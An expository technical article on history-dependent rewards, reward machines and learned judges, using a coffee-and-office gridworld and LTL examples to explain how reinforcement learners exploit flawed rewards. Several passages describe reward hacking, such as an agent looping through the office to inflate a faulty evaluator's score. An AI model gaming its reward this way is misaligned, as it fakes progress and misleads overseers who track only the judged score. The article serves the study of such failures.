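# History-dependent rewards from learned judges, and how reinforcement learners exploit them

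## What does it mean for a reward to depend on history?

In reinforcement learning, a learner, or agent, is trained by trial and error. It receives a number, the reward, after each action and shifts its behaviour towards whatever brings in more. Engineers have used this method to train game-playing programs such as AlphaGo and, at scale since 2022, large language models. Most of the theory assumes that a reward depends only on the present situation and the learner's action in it, but many sensible rewards also depend on what happened earlier. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011) give the example of a care robot that should be rewarded for making sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. Whether the robot should be rewarded for a pill taken at noon depends on when the patient took the previous one.

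History dependence matters more now that trained models assign many of the rewards. These models often read a whole answer, or the record of a whole task, before scoring it, so an early event can change a later score whether or not the designers intended it.

### The basic model

The standard model of the learner's problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has states $S$, actions $A$, probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a)$ for where each action leads, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. The return of one run is the discounted sum of its rewards, $G=\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. A policy $\pi$ is the learner's rule for choosing actions, and its value $J(\pi)$ is its average return. A policy is memoryless if it uses only the current state and history-dependent if it also uses the past. Gaon and Brafman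 (2019) recall in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* that an MDP with discounting always has an optimal policy that is memoryless. Much of the model's appeal is that the learner therefore doesn't need to remember the past.

A few lines of code can compute the reward in a board game, but nobody can write such code for "a helpful answer". Developers instead use a learned evaluator, a trained model whose output serves as the reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), describes the two main kinds: reward models, which developers fit to comparisons between pairs of outputs, and judges, which are language models that score the output directly.

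The judged return is the evaluator's total score for a run, and the true return is what the run is worth by the intended standard. Reward hacking means raising the judged return in ways that leave the true return unchanged or lower it. In a well-known example, an agent in a boat-racing game earned points for picking up items as well as for winning, and learned to circle a small area collecting the same items instead of finishing the race. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a stricter definition, under which two reward functions are hackable if some change of policy raises the value under one and lowers it under the other. It proves that, if the learner may use any randomised policy, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them assigns all policies the same value. Some gap between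 proxy and target therefore nearly always exists, though a particular learner may not find it.

### Coffee first, then the office

A reward is Markovian if the current state, the action and the next state fix it, so that one can write it as $R(s,a,s')$. It is non-Markovian if it can differ for the same state and action because the histories differ. The history up to time $t$ is the sequence $h_t=(s_0,a_0,s_1,\dots,s_t)$, and a non-Markovian reward is a function from histories to numbers:

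$$R:(S\times A)^*\times S\to\mathbb{R},$$

where the star stands for any finite number of state–action pairs. (Writers differ over details. Thiébaux and colleagues feed in the states only, Gaon and Brafman the state–action pairs. Nothing below turns on this.)

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) includes an example set in OfficeWorld, a grid of 12 by 9 squares. The agent earns 1 for going to the coffee machine and then to the office, and 0 otherwise. In the sample history, it starts on square (4,6), steps left to the coffee machine at (3,6), steps back to (4,6), and moves down twice to the office at (4,4), earning 1. If it skipped the coffee machine and moved straight down from (4,6) to the same office, it would earn 0.

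Both runs end with the same step, a move down from (4,5) to (4,4). A function $R(s,a,s')$ assigns a single value to that triple, but the task requires two different values. So no reward defined only on squares and moves can express it.

An MDP whose reward function takes histories instead of states is a non-Markovian reward decision process, or NMRDP. Rens and Raskin (2020), in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, trace the abbreviation to work by Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove in 1996. Only the reward depends on history in this model. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, point out that transitions can also be non-Markovian, meaning that the past changes where an action leads. In OfficeWorld, a step to the left leads to the same place whether or not the agent is holding a cup, so what the agent has learned about getting around stays valid. Trapasso,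 Iocchi and Patrizi (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, use this property to build a faster learning algorithm.

If we cut the map down to the four squares of the story and end the run at the office, a deterministic memoryless policy must always make the same move from square (4,6). If that move is down, the agent reaches the office without coffee and earns 0. If it is left, the agent fetches coffee, comes back to (4,6), goes left again, and never reaches the office. The policy's choice depends only on the current square, so it can't change once the agent has coffee.

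Randomness helps a little. Suppose the agent goes left from (4,6) with probability $p$ and down otherwise. Its value is then $\gamma^3\,p(1-p)/(1-p\gamma^2)$, against $\gamma^3$ for an agent that fetches one coffee and goes straight to the office. With $\gamma=0.9$ the best choice is $p\approx0.70$, and it earns about 49 per cent of what the agent with a memory earns. Part of the loss comes from runs that skip the coffee, and the rest from trips back for coffee the agent already has. (With no discounting, a $p$ very close to 1 gets nearly the full reward, eventually.)

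Gaon and Brafman describe the same failure in a robot that is rewarded for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier. If the robot's state doesn't include past requests, it may learn to make coffee always or never, depending on how often people ask and how much a cup costs to make.

To make the reward an ordinary function of state again, the state needs to record only the part of the past that affects the reward. With four moves available per step, there are more than a million possible action sequences after ten steps, but the reward depends only on whether the agent has been to the coffee machine, so one extra bit in the state is enough. Thiébaux and colleagues use the same approach for a reward given only the first time a goal is achieved. Adding such a record is called state augmentation, and the record is called the memory state. Rens and Raskin show that a finite memory is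 enough for optimal behaviour whenever a finite-state machine can generate the reward. The reward machine is the best-known way to keep that memory.

### Markovian relative to what?

Adding one bit to the state made the reward Markovian, even though the office, the coffee and the payment rule did not change. Whether a reward is Markovian therefore depends on how the task is described. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes in a footnote that the Markov property applies to the particular model, not to the system itself.

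*Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013) defines this formally. Let $\phi$ be any function that takes a history and returns a state. The environment is Markov with $\phi$ if the resulting sequence of states, actions and rewards forms an MDP. Many different functions may satisfy this definition for one environment. In the coffee task, the current square alone does not satisfy it, but the current square plus the coffee bit does. So does the entire history, since a reward that depends on the history is then a reward that depends on the state. Using the entire history is nearly useless for a learner that keeps a table of states, because no state occurs twice within a run. A neural network that generalises from one history to similar ones can still use it.

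Language models are the important case. In the usual formulation, which Yang and colleagues set out, the state is the prompt plus all the text generated so far, and each action adds a token (a word or piece of a word) to the end of that text to form the next state. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) uses the same construction, with a reward that is zero at every step until the model emits the end-of-sequence token, and then equals the evaluator's score for the completed response.

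Under this description, any score of the text is Markovian. An evaluator may mark an answer down because its last paragraph contradicts its first, or reward a correction only if there was an earlier mistake to correct. The score is still a function of the current state, because the state includes the earlier text. The same is true of the coffee run when it is written out as text, since the trip to the machine appears a few lines above the arrival at the office. So when a language model with its full context exploits an evaluator that reads only the same text, hidden history cannot be the explanation, because the model had access to everything the score depended on.

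### When the learner's view is incomplete

The full text is often too long to keep. Yang and colleagues note that developers commonly truncate the context to a fixed window, and they list systems that replace past turns with a summary or erase intermediate steps. *MarkovSim* (2026), which concerns agents that run long computer simulations, describes the weaknesses of four common methods. Truncation loses whatever lies beyond the cut. A summary may omit what a later task needs. Splitting the work among several agents can fail at the hand-off between them, and an external store helps only if it returns the right item at the right time.

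Even mild trimming of an agent's context can remove the fact that determines the reward. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) examines one popular method, which keeps the agent's reasoning and actions in full but condenses older observations. Suppose an office agent using this method pressed the button on the coffee machine forty turns ago, and the machine displayed a message that it was out of beans. The context still includes the press but no longer includes the message. An evaluator that reads the complete log will give a reward of 0 when the agent reaches the office, but nothing in the agent's current input distinguishes this run from one that will receive 1.

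This situation is called partial observability, meaning that the learner's observations do not determine the underlying state. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) models language-model agents this way, with a reward that depends on the whole trajectory and an agent that sees only a bounded window of it. Trapasso and colleagues also distinguish NMRDPs by whether the agent can observe the memory state. If it can, the problem is an ordinary MDP over the larger state. Otherwise, the problem is partially observable, and their method does not cover it.

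How much can a lossy summary cost? Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, prove a bound. Write $V^*(H_t)$ for the best return achievable from the full history, $V^*(z_t)$ for the best achievable from the summary $z_t$, and $Y_t$ for whatever facts the future rewards depend on. If rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, then under their assumptions

$$\mathbb{E}\,|V^*(H_t)-V^*(z_t)|\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt2\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sup_k I(Y_k;H_k\mid z_k)}.$$

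The quantity under the root is the information about $Y$ that is in the history but not in the summary. If the summary keeps all of the history's information about $Y$, the right side is zero, and so is the gap.

The bound is a weak estimate of actual damage. Suppose the summary drops the coffee bit, and the bit was as uncertain as a coin toss. The loss is then about 0.69 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information). With $\gamma=0.9$ the formula allows a gap of about 118 times $R_{\max}$, although no two returns in such a problem can differ by more than 20 times $R_{\max}$. The bound is informative only when the loss is below about 0.02 nats. The same work gives a more practical warning that a summariser which receives only its previous summary and the newest observation cannot recover a detail it has left out, unless the detail turns up again.

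A learner with its full context can also lack information that the evaluator has. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) deliberately created this gap in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, using questions drawn from roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The learner, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, answered each question without the source passage, while a judge scored the answer using the passage and a list of weighted criteria. The trained model reached 71.7 per cent of the available score on held-out questions, so hiding the passage did not prevent learning.

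The reason, I think one can fairly say, is that the passage was hidden but not variable.

Each question came with a single passage, so the same answer to the same question earned the same score, apart from noise in the judge. The learner could therefore find out by trial what scored well. But the same answer can earn different scores when the same visible text can come with different hidden facts, just as an agent can be on the office square with or without coffee.

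### Missing information and wrong judgment

So far, we have assumed that the evaluator rewards the right thing. Suppose instead that it gives a reward of 1 for every arrival at the office after the first coffee, although the intended task was a single delivery. Suppose also that the agent observes the coffee bit, so it has all the information this reward depends on. The best policy is then to fetch one coffee and walk in and out of the office until time runs out. Ignoring the discount, ten arrivals give a judged return of 10 but a true return of 1.

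That is a different problem from the forgetful agent's, and the two are easy to confuse because history figures in both.

With *missing information*, the learner cannot see something the reward depends on. Even if the evaluator has no flaws, the best policy available to the learner earns a lower score from it than the best policy that could use the full history.

With *wrong judgment*, the evaluator scores some histories higher than the intended standard does, relative to others. The learner may see everything.

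The two faults also have different symptoms. An agent that lacks the coffee bit arrives without coffee or dithers by the machine, and its judged and true returns are both low. The agent that walks in and out has an excellent judged return, so someone who watches only that number will conclude that training is going well. Both faults can be present at once.

A common way of modelling human raters shows how the two get mixed up. Early, Bewley and colleagues, in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, suppose that a person who watches a run carries along a hidden state $h$, which each new step updates, and that the person's total score is

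$$G=\sum_t R(s_t,a_t,h_{t+1}),\qquad h_{t+1}=\delta(h_t,s_t,a_t).$$

They interpret $h$ in two ways. It may be a feature of the environment that the rater can detect but the state omits. In one of their test tasks, a treasure gives a reward only if the agent has already collected a key, but the state includes only the agent's position. This is the same problem as in the coffee task. Or $h$ may be a feature of the rater: a mood, a preference about the order of events, or a bias such as the peak-end rule, by which people judge an experience largely by its most intense moment and its last one.

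The equation is the same whether $h$ is a relevant fact or a bias, so a model that fits the scores well will recover $h$ without indicating which it is. Knowing whether $h$ comes from the environment or the rater doesn't settle the question either, because a rater can have a legitimate preference about order, such as getting coffee before going to the office. It is a relevant fact if the intended standard also depends on it and a bias otherwise, and this cannot be determined from the evaluator's scores alone.

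## How can a history-dependent task be made to depend on state again?

The coffee task needed one extra bit of state. A designer might prefer to keep the state unchanged and look for different rewards on squares and moves that lead to the right behaviour, even if they don't copy the original payment rule. Such rewards exist for some tasks, but Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that they don't exist for others.

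### Tasks that no Markovian reward can express

Abel and colleagues start from the behaviour someone wants, for example a set of acceptable policies, and ask whether any Markovian reward gives those policies a higher value than all the others. One of their counterexamples has two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$, and two actions, $a$ and $b$. The task is to use each action in exactly one state, so the acceptable policies are $ab$ (take $a$ in $s_0$ and $b$ in $s_1$) and $ba$, and the unacceptable ones are $aa$ and $bb$.

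Suppose that a run visits $s_0$, then $s_1$, and then ends, whichever actions the agent takes. Let $x_a$ and $x_b$ be the rewards for the two actions in $s_0$, and $y_a$ and $y_b$ the discounted rewards for them in $s_1$. The four policies have the values

$$J(ab)=x_a+y_b,\quad J(ba)=x_b+y_a,\quad J(aa)=x_a+y_a,\quad J(bb)=x_b+y_b,$$

so $J(ab)+J(ba)=J(aa)+J(bb)$. If both acceptable policies had higher values than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger. No choice of the four numbers can achieve that.

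The problem is that the reward in $s_1$ can't depend on what the agent did in $s_0$. A history-dependent reward solves this by giving 1 for the second action if it differs from the first. The learner still needs no memory to do well at this task, because "$a$ in $s_0$, $b$ in $s_1$" is a memoryless policy that earns the full reward. In the coffee task, both the reward and the policy must depend on the past.

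Abel and colleagues tested how common such tasks are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. They tested 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, there were some sets that no Markovian reward could express, and their share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. I wouldn't read much into the exact shares, since people don't choose their goals by drawing policies at random. Some sets also fail on a technicality. Two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches must have the same value, so no reward can favour one over the other.

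Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, set a stricter standard by defining a task as a ranking of all policies. Training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must rank the mediocre ones correctly too. They find that Markovian rewards can express few of the rankings in three families of tasks. They also show that a Markovian reward always exists if it only has to make one chosen deterministic, memoryless policy optimal.

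Multi-objective tasks combine several rewards, such as speed and safety. A single Markovian reward can reproduce the combined ranking only if the rule for combining them is equivalent to a weighted sum. That excludes rules like "do as well as possible on the worst objective" and "meet the safety threshold, then maximise speed", except in degenerate cases.

In risk-sensitive tasks, the designer might prefer a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this caution by applying a concave function to the total return. Skalse and Abate prove that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, if two Markovian rewards rank all conceivable trajectories alike, their returns differ only by a scale factor and an added constant. So no Markovian reward can reproduce the concave function needed to model this caution.

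Modal tasks concern what the agent could do, as in "always be able to get back to the start". An ordinary reward can express such a task in any one known environment. But no single reward can express it in every environment, unless the modal part makes no difference to the task. In this example, writing a reward for a given environment means working out by hand from which states the agent can get back to the start.

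Letting the reward depend on history removes only some of these limits. It deals with risk: the designer pays nothing until the end of the run and then pays a concave function of the total, so the state needs a record of the running total. (The limit can also disappear without any addition if the environment is a tree, in which no state recurs, because each state then already determines its own past. The growing text of a language model is such a tree.)

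History does not help with the worst-objective rule. An agent might have a single choice between one action that scores 1 on safety and 0 on speed, and another that scores 0 on safety and 1 on speed. Either action alone leaves the worst objective at 0, but tossing a coin to choose between them averages one half on both, so the rule ranks the coin toss first. Under any reward function, with or without history, the value of the coin toss is the average of the two actions' values, so it can't exceed both. Modal tasks also remain difficult, because a record of what the agent did doesn't necessarily include what it could have done.

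### The reward machine

For tasks that do turn on the past, the designer needs a way to write down which past events matter. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, use a finite-state machine for this purpose. They begin with a set $P$ of named events, here $c$ for being at the coffee machine and $o$ for being at the office. A labelling function $L(s,a,s')$ gives the set of events that occur in each step of the environment. In its simple form, a reward machine is then a tuple

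$$\langle U,\;u_0,\;F,\;\delta_u,\;\delta_r\rangle,$$

with finitely many machine states $U$, a starting state $u_0$, and terminal states $F$ that end the task. The transition function $\delta_u(u,\sigma)$ gives the next machine state when the events $\sigma$ occur in machine state $u$, and the reward function $\delta_r(u,\sigma)$ gives the payment. (In the general form, each machine state has its own Markovian reward function over $s$, $a$ and $s'$, which lets the designer add things like a charge for fuel.)

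The coffee task needs two ordinary machine states, $u_0$ for "no coffee yet" and $u_1$ for "has coffee", and a terminal state $t$. The event $c$ takes the machine from $u_0$ to $u_1$ and pays 0. The event $o$ takes it from $u_1$ to $t$ and pays 1. In every other case the machine stays where it is and pays 0. The successful run from the OfficeWorld example looks like this:

| Step | Move | Events | Machine state | Reward |
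|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left, (4,6) to (3,6) | $\{c\}$ | $u_0\to u_1$ | 0 |
| 2 | right, (3,6) to (4,6) | none | $u_1\to u_1$ | 0 |
| 3 | down, (4,6) to (4,5) | none | $u_1\to u_1$ | 0 |
| 4 | down, (4,5) to (4,4) | $\{o\}$ | $u_1\to t$ | 1 |

An agent that skips the coffee and walks straight down also reaches (4,4), where event $o$ occurs, but the machine is still in $u_0$, so the reward is 0.

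Prohibitions can be encoded in the same way. Toro Icarte and colleagues place breakable decorations in their office environment, and if the agent steps on one, the machine moves to a terminal state and gives no reward. Designers can also write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for requirements over time, and have software translate them into machines.

### Pairing the two kinds of state

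The machine only helps the learner if the learner can see which state the machine is in. The standard construction, called the product, makes each state a pair $(s,u)$ of an environment state and a machine state. While the task is running, the new transition probabilities and rewards are

$$p'\big((s',u')\mid(s,u),a\big)=\begin{cases}p(s'\mid s,a)&\text{if }u'=\delta_u(u,L(s,a,s')),\\0&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

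$$r'\big((s,u),a,(s',u')\big)=\delta_r\big(u,L(s,a,s')\big).$$

The environment's transitions are unchanged, and events determine how the machine state changes. The reward depends only on the current pair of environment and machine states, the action, and the next pair, so it is Markovian.

Describing the task in terms of pairs loses nothing, as Rens, Raskin and colleagues (2020) explain in *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*. The machine is deterministic, so each history in the original environment corresponds to exactly one history of pairs, and each policy in one description has a counterpart with the same value in the other. The product is an ordinary MDP, so it has an optimal memoryless policy. That policy chooses actions based on the current pair, which in the original environment means the current square and a finite memory.

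At square (4,6), where the memoryless policy over squares got stuck, a policy over pairs can go left at $((4,6),u_0)$ and down at $((4,6),u_1)$.

Adding the machine's state to the environment's state makes the state space larger. The 12-by-9 OfficeWorld grid has 108 squares, so the coffee task has 216 pairs of square and machine state in which the agent still has a decision to make. (The formal product has 324, because it also pairs every square with the terminal state.) If the agent must fetch both coffee and mail, in either order, the machine needs four ordinary states and the number of pairs rises to 432. With ten items in any order, the machine needs $2^{10}$ states to track which items the agent already has, which makes 110,592 pairs. Ten errands in a fixed order need only ten machine states and 1,080 pairs. The number of pairs therefore depends less on the length of the history than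 on how many distinctions within it affect the reward.

### Learning about every machine state at once

Any reinforcement learning method can work on the pairs. Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate $q(s,u,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in the pair $(s,u)$. After every step, it moves the relevant estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Used this way, Q-learning learns only about the machine state the agent is in. An agent that reaches the office without coffee learns only that doing so earns no reward.

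Q-learning for reward machines, or QRM, gets more out of the same step. Given the machine, the learner can work out what the step would have paid in every other machine state. So after moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$, it updates the estimates for every $u$ in $U$:

$$q_u(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;(1-\alpha)\,q_u(s,a)+\alpha\Big[\delta_r(u,\sigma)+\gamma\max_{a'}q_{u'}(s',a')\Big],$$

with $\sigma=L(s,a,s')$ and $u'=\delta_u(u,\sigma)$. Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and the future term drops out if $u'$ is terminal.

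Suppose all estimates start at 0, with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.9$, and the agent steps down into the office without coffee. The estimate for that step stays at 0 in $u_0$ but rises to 0.5 in $u_1$, because the same step with coffee would have earned a reward of 1. If the agent later moves from (4,6) to (4,5), still without coffee, the estimate for that move in $u_1$ rises to 0.225, so the agent is learning the way to the office with coffee before it has ever picked any up.

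These imagined experiences are sound only because the machine state doesn't affect movement. If carrying coffee made the agent slip more often, a step taken without coffee would give the wrong probabilities for a step taken with it. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that when movement is unaffected, the method converges to an optimal policy, provided the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. The method takes more computation because it makes one update per machine state at every step.

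In their experiments, the gain was sometimes large. In one task, a simulated running robot was rewarded for each lap it completed between two points. A version of the method that uses one neural network for all machine states reached about nine laps per run. The same underlying algorithm, given the pairs but not the imagined experiences, did no better than random after 30 million steps. In another task, the robot had to pass a chain of markers and was rewarded only at the last one. The imagined experiences helped little and unreliably in that task because the robot rarely came near a reward in any machine state.

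A learner could also take in the raw history instead of using a machine. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, gave a standard deep Q-network the last 100 states as input. That should have been enough for their tasks, but the network still did much worse than learners with a machine state. This shows that a learner can have the relevant fact in its input and still not learn to use it. The comparison doesn't settle whether raw history would be enough for language models, whose networks suit long sequences far better.

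### Learning the machine from data

So far the designer has supplied the machine, but when nobody can write it down, the learner may be able to infer it from rewards. Two histories can share a machine state if the same future events would earn the same rewards after either one. An agent that has wandered the corridors and one that has visited the office without coffee can therefore share $u_0$. An agent that has collected coffee must be in a different state, $u_1$, because going to the office now earns it a reward of 1 instead of 0.

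Rens and colleagues build on $L^*$, Dana Angluin's algorithm for carrying out such tests systematically. $L^*$ fills a table with the rewards for chosen sequences of events and proposes a machine once the table is complete. To fill in an entry, the agent has to make the sequence happen, which is difficult when actions have uncertain results. The agent therefore computes the strategy most likely to produce the sequence and starts again whenever events deviate from it. Once it has a machine, the agent follows the best policy for that machine until a reward contradicts the machine's prediction, and then goes back to learning.

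The method assumes the agent knows the transition probabilities and the labelling function, and can reset the environment at will. It also uses a human expert's estimate of the average reward a good policy should achieve. If the proposed machine predicts a lower average reward than this, the agent acts at random until it finds a contradiction. Provided the expert's estimate does not exceed the true optimum, the agent will with probability 1 reach a machine that predicts at least the estimated reward. It will then either earn the predicted reward in the long run or discover an error in the machine. The agent may never replace a machine that is wrong only about histories it no longer visits.

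Numerical rewards may not be available. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) presents REMAP, an algorithm that learns the machine mainly by asking a teacher which of two sequences is better, or whether they are equally good. REMAP fills the table with unknowns instead of numbers, merges the unknowns that the teacher rates as equal, and uses a constraint solver to find values consistent with the teacher's answers. The teacher then checks the resulting machine and, if it is wrong, must supply a sequence on which it fails, along with the correct value.

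For a machine with $n$ states and $k$ possible outputs, REMAP needs at most $n+k-1$ of these checks. The number of comparisons grows roughly with $mn^2\ln(mn^2)$, where $m$ is the length of the longest counterexample. The experiments covered 14 tasks from OfficeWorld and a Minecraft-like grid. With exact checks, REMAP is guaranteed to find the right machine. When the teacher checked only a random sample of sequences, the chance of success approached 1 as the sample grew. These results require a teacher whose comparisons never contradict one another and who knows the correct values of the counterexamples, and human raters don't meet those requirements.

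Noise causes a different problem. If the same events earn 0.95 one time and 1 another, no deterministic machine can fit both, and a learner that requires an exact fit may keep adding states to explain the noise. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) let each transition give a random reward. Their learner looks for the smallest machine whose average reward for each transition is within a known distance $\varepsilon$ of every reward observed for it, then re-estimates the averages as more data arrive. It learned good policies in two noisy test environments, where an earlier method for deterministic machines timed out while trying larger and larger machines.

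The method needs a known bound on the noise. To keep noise from hiding real differences, it also requires any two reward distributions that fit inside the same window of width $2\varepsilon$ to have the same mean. A reward spread evenly between 0 and 1 and another spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.2 break this rule, because both fit inside the window from 0 to 1 but their means are 0.5 and 0.15. Averaging also does not remove a consistent error. If an evaluator always gives 0.3 too much reward after a certain event, the mean includes the extra 0.3, and the learned machine will output it too.

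All three of these methods assume that a labelling function is given. Krug and Neider avoid needing one by putting conditions on the raw state, such as "$x$ is between 2 and 3", directly on the machine's transitions. The user supplies either the possible conditions or just their form, such as a box with unknown edges, and a solver finds the smallest machine that fits every reward sequence that contradicted an earlier machine. On a grid version of OfficeWorld, the method recovered a machine equivalent to the true one and led to optimal policies. In a continuous version, it misplaced some edges by up to about 0.002 of a square, and the policies were good but not optimal.

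The method needs rewards without noise, and its convergence proof assumes that the supplied form can express the true conditions. The user therefore still has to know roughly what an event looks like. A user can describe a room as a box in floor-plan coordinates, but a text has no obvious coordinates in which "the agent has already apologised" is a box.

### What the construction leaves open

A reward machine has a finite memory. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that it can express exactly those rewards that depend only on which of a finite set of regular expressions the history matches. Regular expressions can describe sequences, alternatives and loops, but not unlimited counting. For example, if runs can be any length, a reward machine cannot reward reaching the office only when the agent has visited the coffee machine more often than the mail room. If runs last at most 100 steps, the difference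 between the two counts lies between −100 and 100, so 201 machine states are enough, but the learner then faces 21,708 pairs of grid cell and machine state on the small grid.

The machine also responds only to the events that someone chose to name. If there is no event for spilling the coffee, an agent that arrives with an empty cup gets full payment. (Even a well-chosen set of events is useful only if the labelling function reports them correctly, which a trained detector may not do.)

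The most important limit is that the proofs guarantee only that the learner will optimise the reward in the machine, whatever that reward is. We get the faulty evaluator from earlier if we change one transition in the coffee machine above, so that arriving at the office in $u_1$ gives a reward of 1 and leads back to $u_1$ instead of ending the task. The product is still an ordinary MDP, and QRM still converges to an optimal policy, which is now to walk in and out of the office. The imagined experiences may help the learner find that policy sooner.

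A person can at least inspect a written machine and notice a loop that keeps giving reward. Learning the machine from data does not correct the fault, because under each of the learning methods above, a machine is correct if it agrees with the source of the rewards or comparisons. A machine learned from an evaluator that rewards every arrival will therefore contain the same loop.

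## What goes wrong when temporal-logic tasks are turned into rewards?

The designer of a reward machine chooses its rewards directly. With linear temporal logic (LTL), the designer specifies only which runs are acceptable, and software derives the rewards from that specification. The derived rewards can be wrong even when the specification is exactly right.

### From a formula to an automaton

An LTL formula combines named events, such as $c$ and $o$ from the coffee task, with "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$), "not" ($\neg$) and four main operators:

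- $\mathsf{X}\varphi$: $\varphi$ holds at the next step.
- $\mathsf{F}\varphi$: $\varphi$ holds now or at some later step.
- $\mathsf{G}\varphi$: $\varphi$ holds now and at every later step.
- $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$: $\psi$ holds sooner or later, and $\varphi$ holds at every step before that.

The task "coffee, then office" is written $\mathsf{F}(c\wedge\mathsf{F}\,o)$. An endless task such as "visit A and B forever, never C" is written $\mathsf{GF}A\wedge\mathsf{GF}B\wedge\mathsf{G}\neg C$. $\mathsf{GF}A$ means that at every step the agent will visit A again, so it visits A infinitely often. The reverse order, $\mathsf{FG}A$, means that from some step onwards the agent stays in A forever.

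Software translates the formula into an automaton, which tracks events as a reward machine does but has an acceptance condition in place of rewards. This condition separates the infinite runs that satisfy the formula from those that violate it. Tasks that a finite automaton can check in this way are called ω-regular, and they include every task expressible in LTL. The agent then learns in the product of the environment and the automaton.

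For the coffee task, the designer can give a reward of 1 when the automaton reaches its "done" state. The endless task has no such state, so it needs step-by-step rewards whose total is highest for the policies most likely to satisfy the formula. The first attempt to design such rewards failed.

### Rewards from a Rabin automaton

Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, used a Rabin automaton, whose acceptance condition is a list of pairs $(G_i,B_i)$ of good and bad sets of states. A run satisfies the formula if, for at least one pair, it visits $G_i$ infinitely often and $B_i$ only finitely often. They gave each pair its own reward function, positive in $G_i$, negative in $B_i$ and 0 elsewhere, and trained one policy per pair. They stated as a theorem that if some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, at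 least one of the trained policies does too, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough.

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, refuted this with a grid of four squares. The agent starts in one corner. Its neighbour in the same row carries the label $g_0$, its neighbour in the same column $g_1$, and the opposite corner $b$. The action "rest" keeps the agent where it is. The action "go" moves it to the other square in its row with probability $p$ and to the other square in its column with probability $1-p$. The formula is

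$$\big[(\mathsf{FG}\,g_0)\vee(\mathsf{FG}\,g_1)\big]\wedge\mathsf{G}\neg b,$$

so the agent must settle in $g_0$ or in $g_1$ and never enter $b$. This is easy: go once, then rest.

The automaton has one pair for settling in $g_0$ and another for settling in $g_1$. The first pair's reward is positive for every step in $g_0$ and negative for every step in $g_1$. Suppose $p=\tfrac12$ and the first move takes the agent to $g_1$. Resting there forever satisfies the formula but brings a penalty at every step. The agent therefore does better to go again, which returns it to the start half the time and takes it into $b$ the other half. If $x$ is the chance that an agent acting this way from the start ends up in $g_0$, then $x=\tfrac12+\tfrac14x$, so $x=\tfrac23$. The second pair's reward has the same effect with $g_0$ and $g_1$ swapped.

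| Policy | Settles in $g_0$ | Settles in $g_1$ | Enters $b$ | Satisfies the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go once, then rest | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Best under the first reward | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Best under the second reward | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

For general $p$, the two failures have success rates of $1/(2-p)$ and $1/(1+p)$. A larger penalty only makes resting in the "wrong" square less attractive. The formula lets the agent see where it lands before choosing where to settle, but each reward function commits it to one square in advance.

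A single pair with no bad states can also fail, because taking accepting transitions more often increases the reward without making the policy more likely to satisfy the formula. Hahn and colleagues compare a policy that is certain to take an accepting transition every ten steps with one that has a 50 per cent chance of taking one at every step and otherwise never takes one. The first policy is better because it always satisfies the formula. But if each accepting transition earns a reward of 1, the first policy averages 0.1 per step and the second averages 0.5.

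No learned judge is involved here, but this is still reward hacking if we take satisfying the formula as the true return and the accumulated reward as the judged return. The agent observes both its square and the automaton's state, so the problem is wrong judgment rather than missing information. The error arose after the designer had correctly specified which histories count, and checking only the formula would not have revealed it.

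### Büchi automata and a lottery

To repair the conversion, Hahn and colleagues switched to Büchi automata, which accept a run if it takes an accepting transition infinitely often. These automata have one condition and no bad set, so nobody has to choose a pair in advance. Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express formulas like $\mathsf{FG}\,g_0$, so the repair uses limit-deterministic ones, which allow a guess before they enter a deterministic part that contains all the accepting transitions. In the product, the guess becomes one of the agent's choices. On the four squares, the agent can go once, see where it is, and then commit to "$g_0$ from now on" or "$g_1$ from now on".

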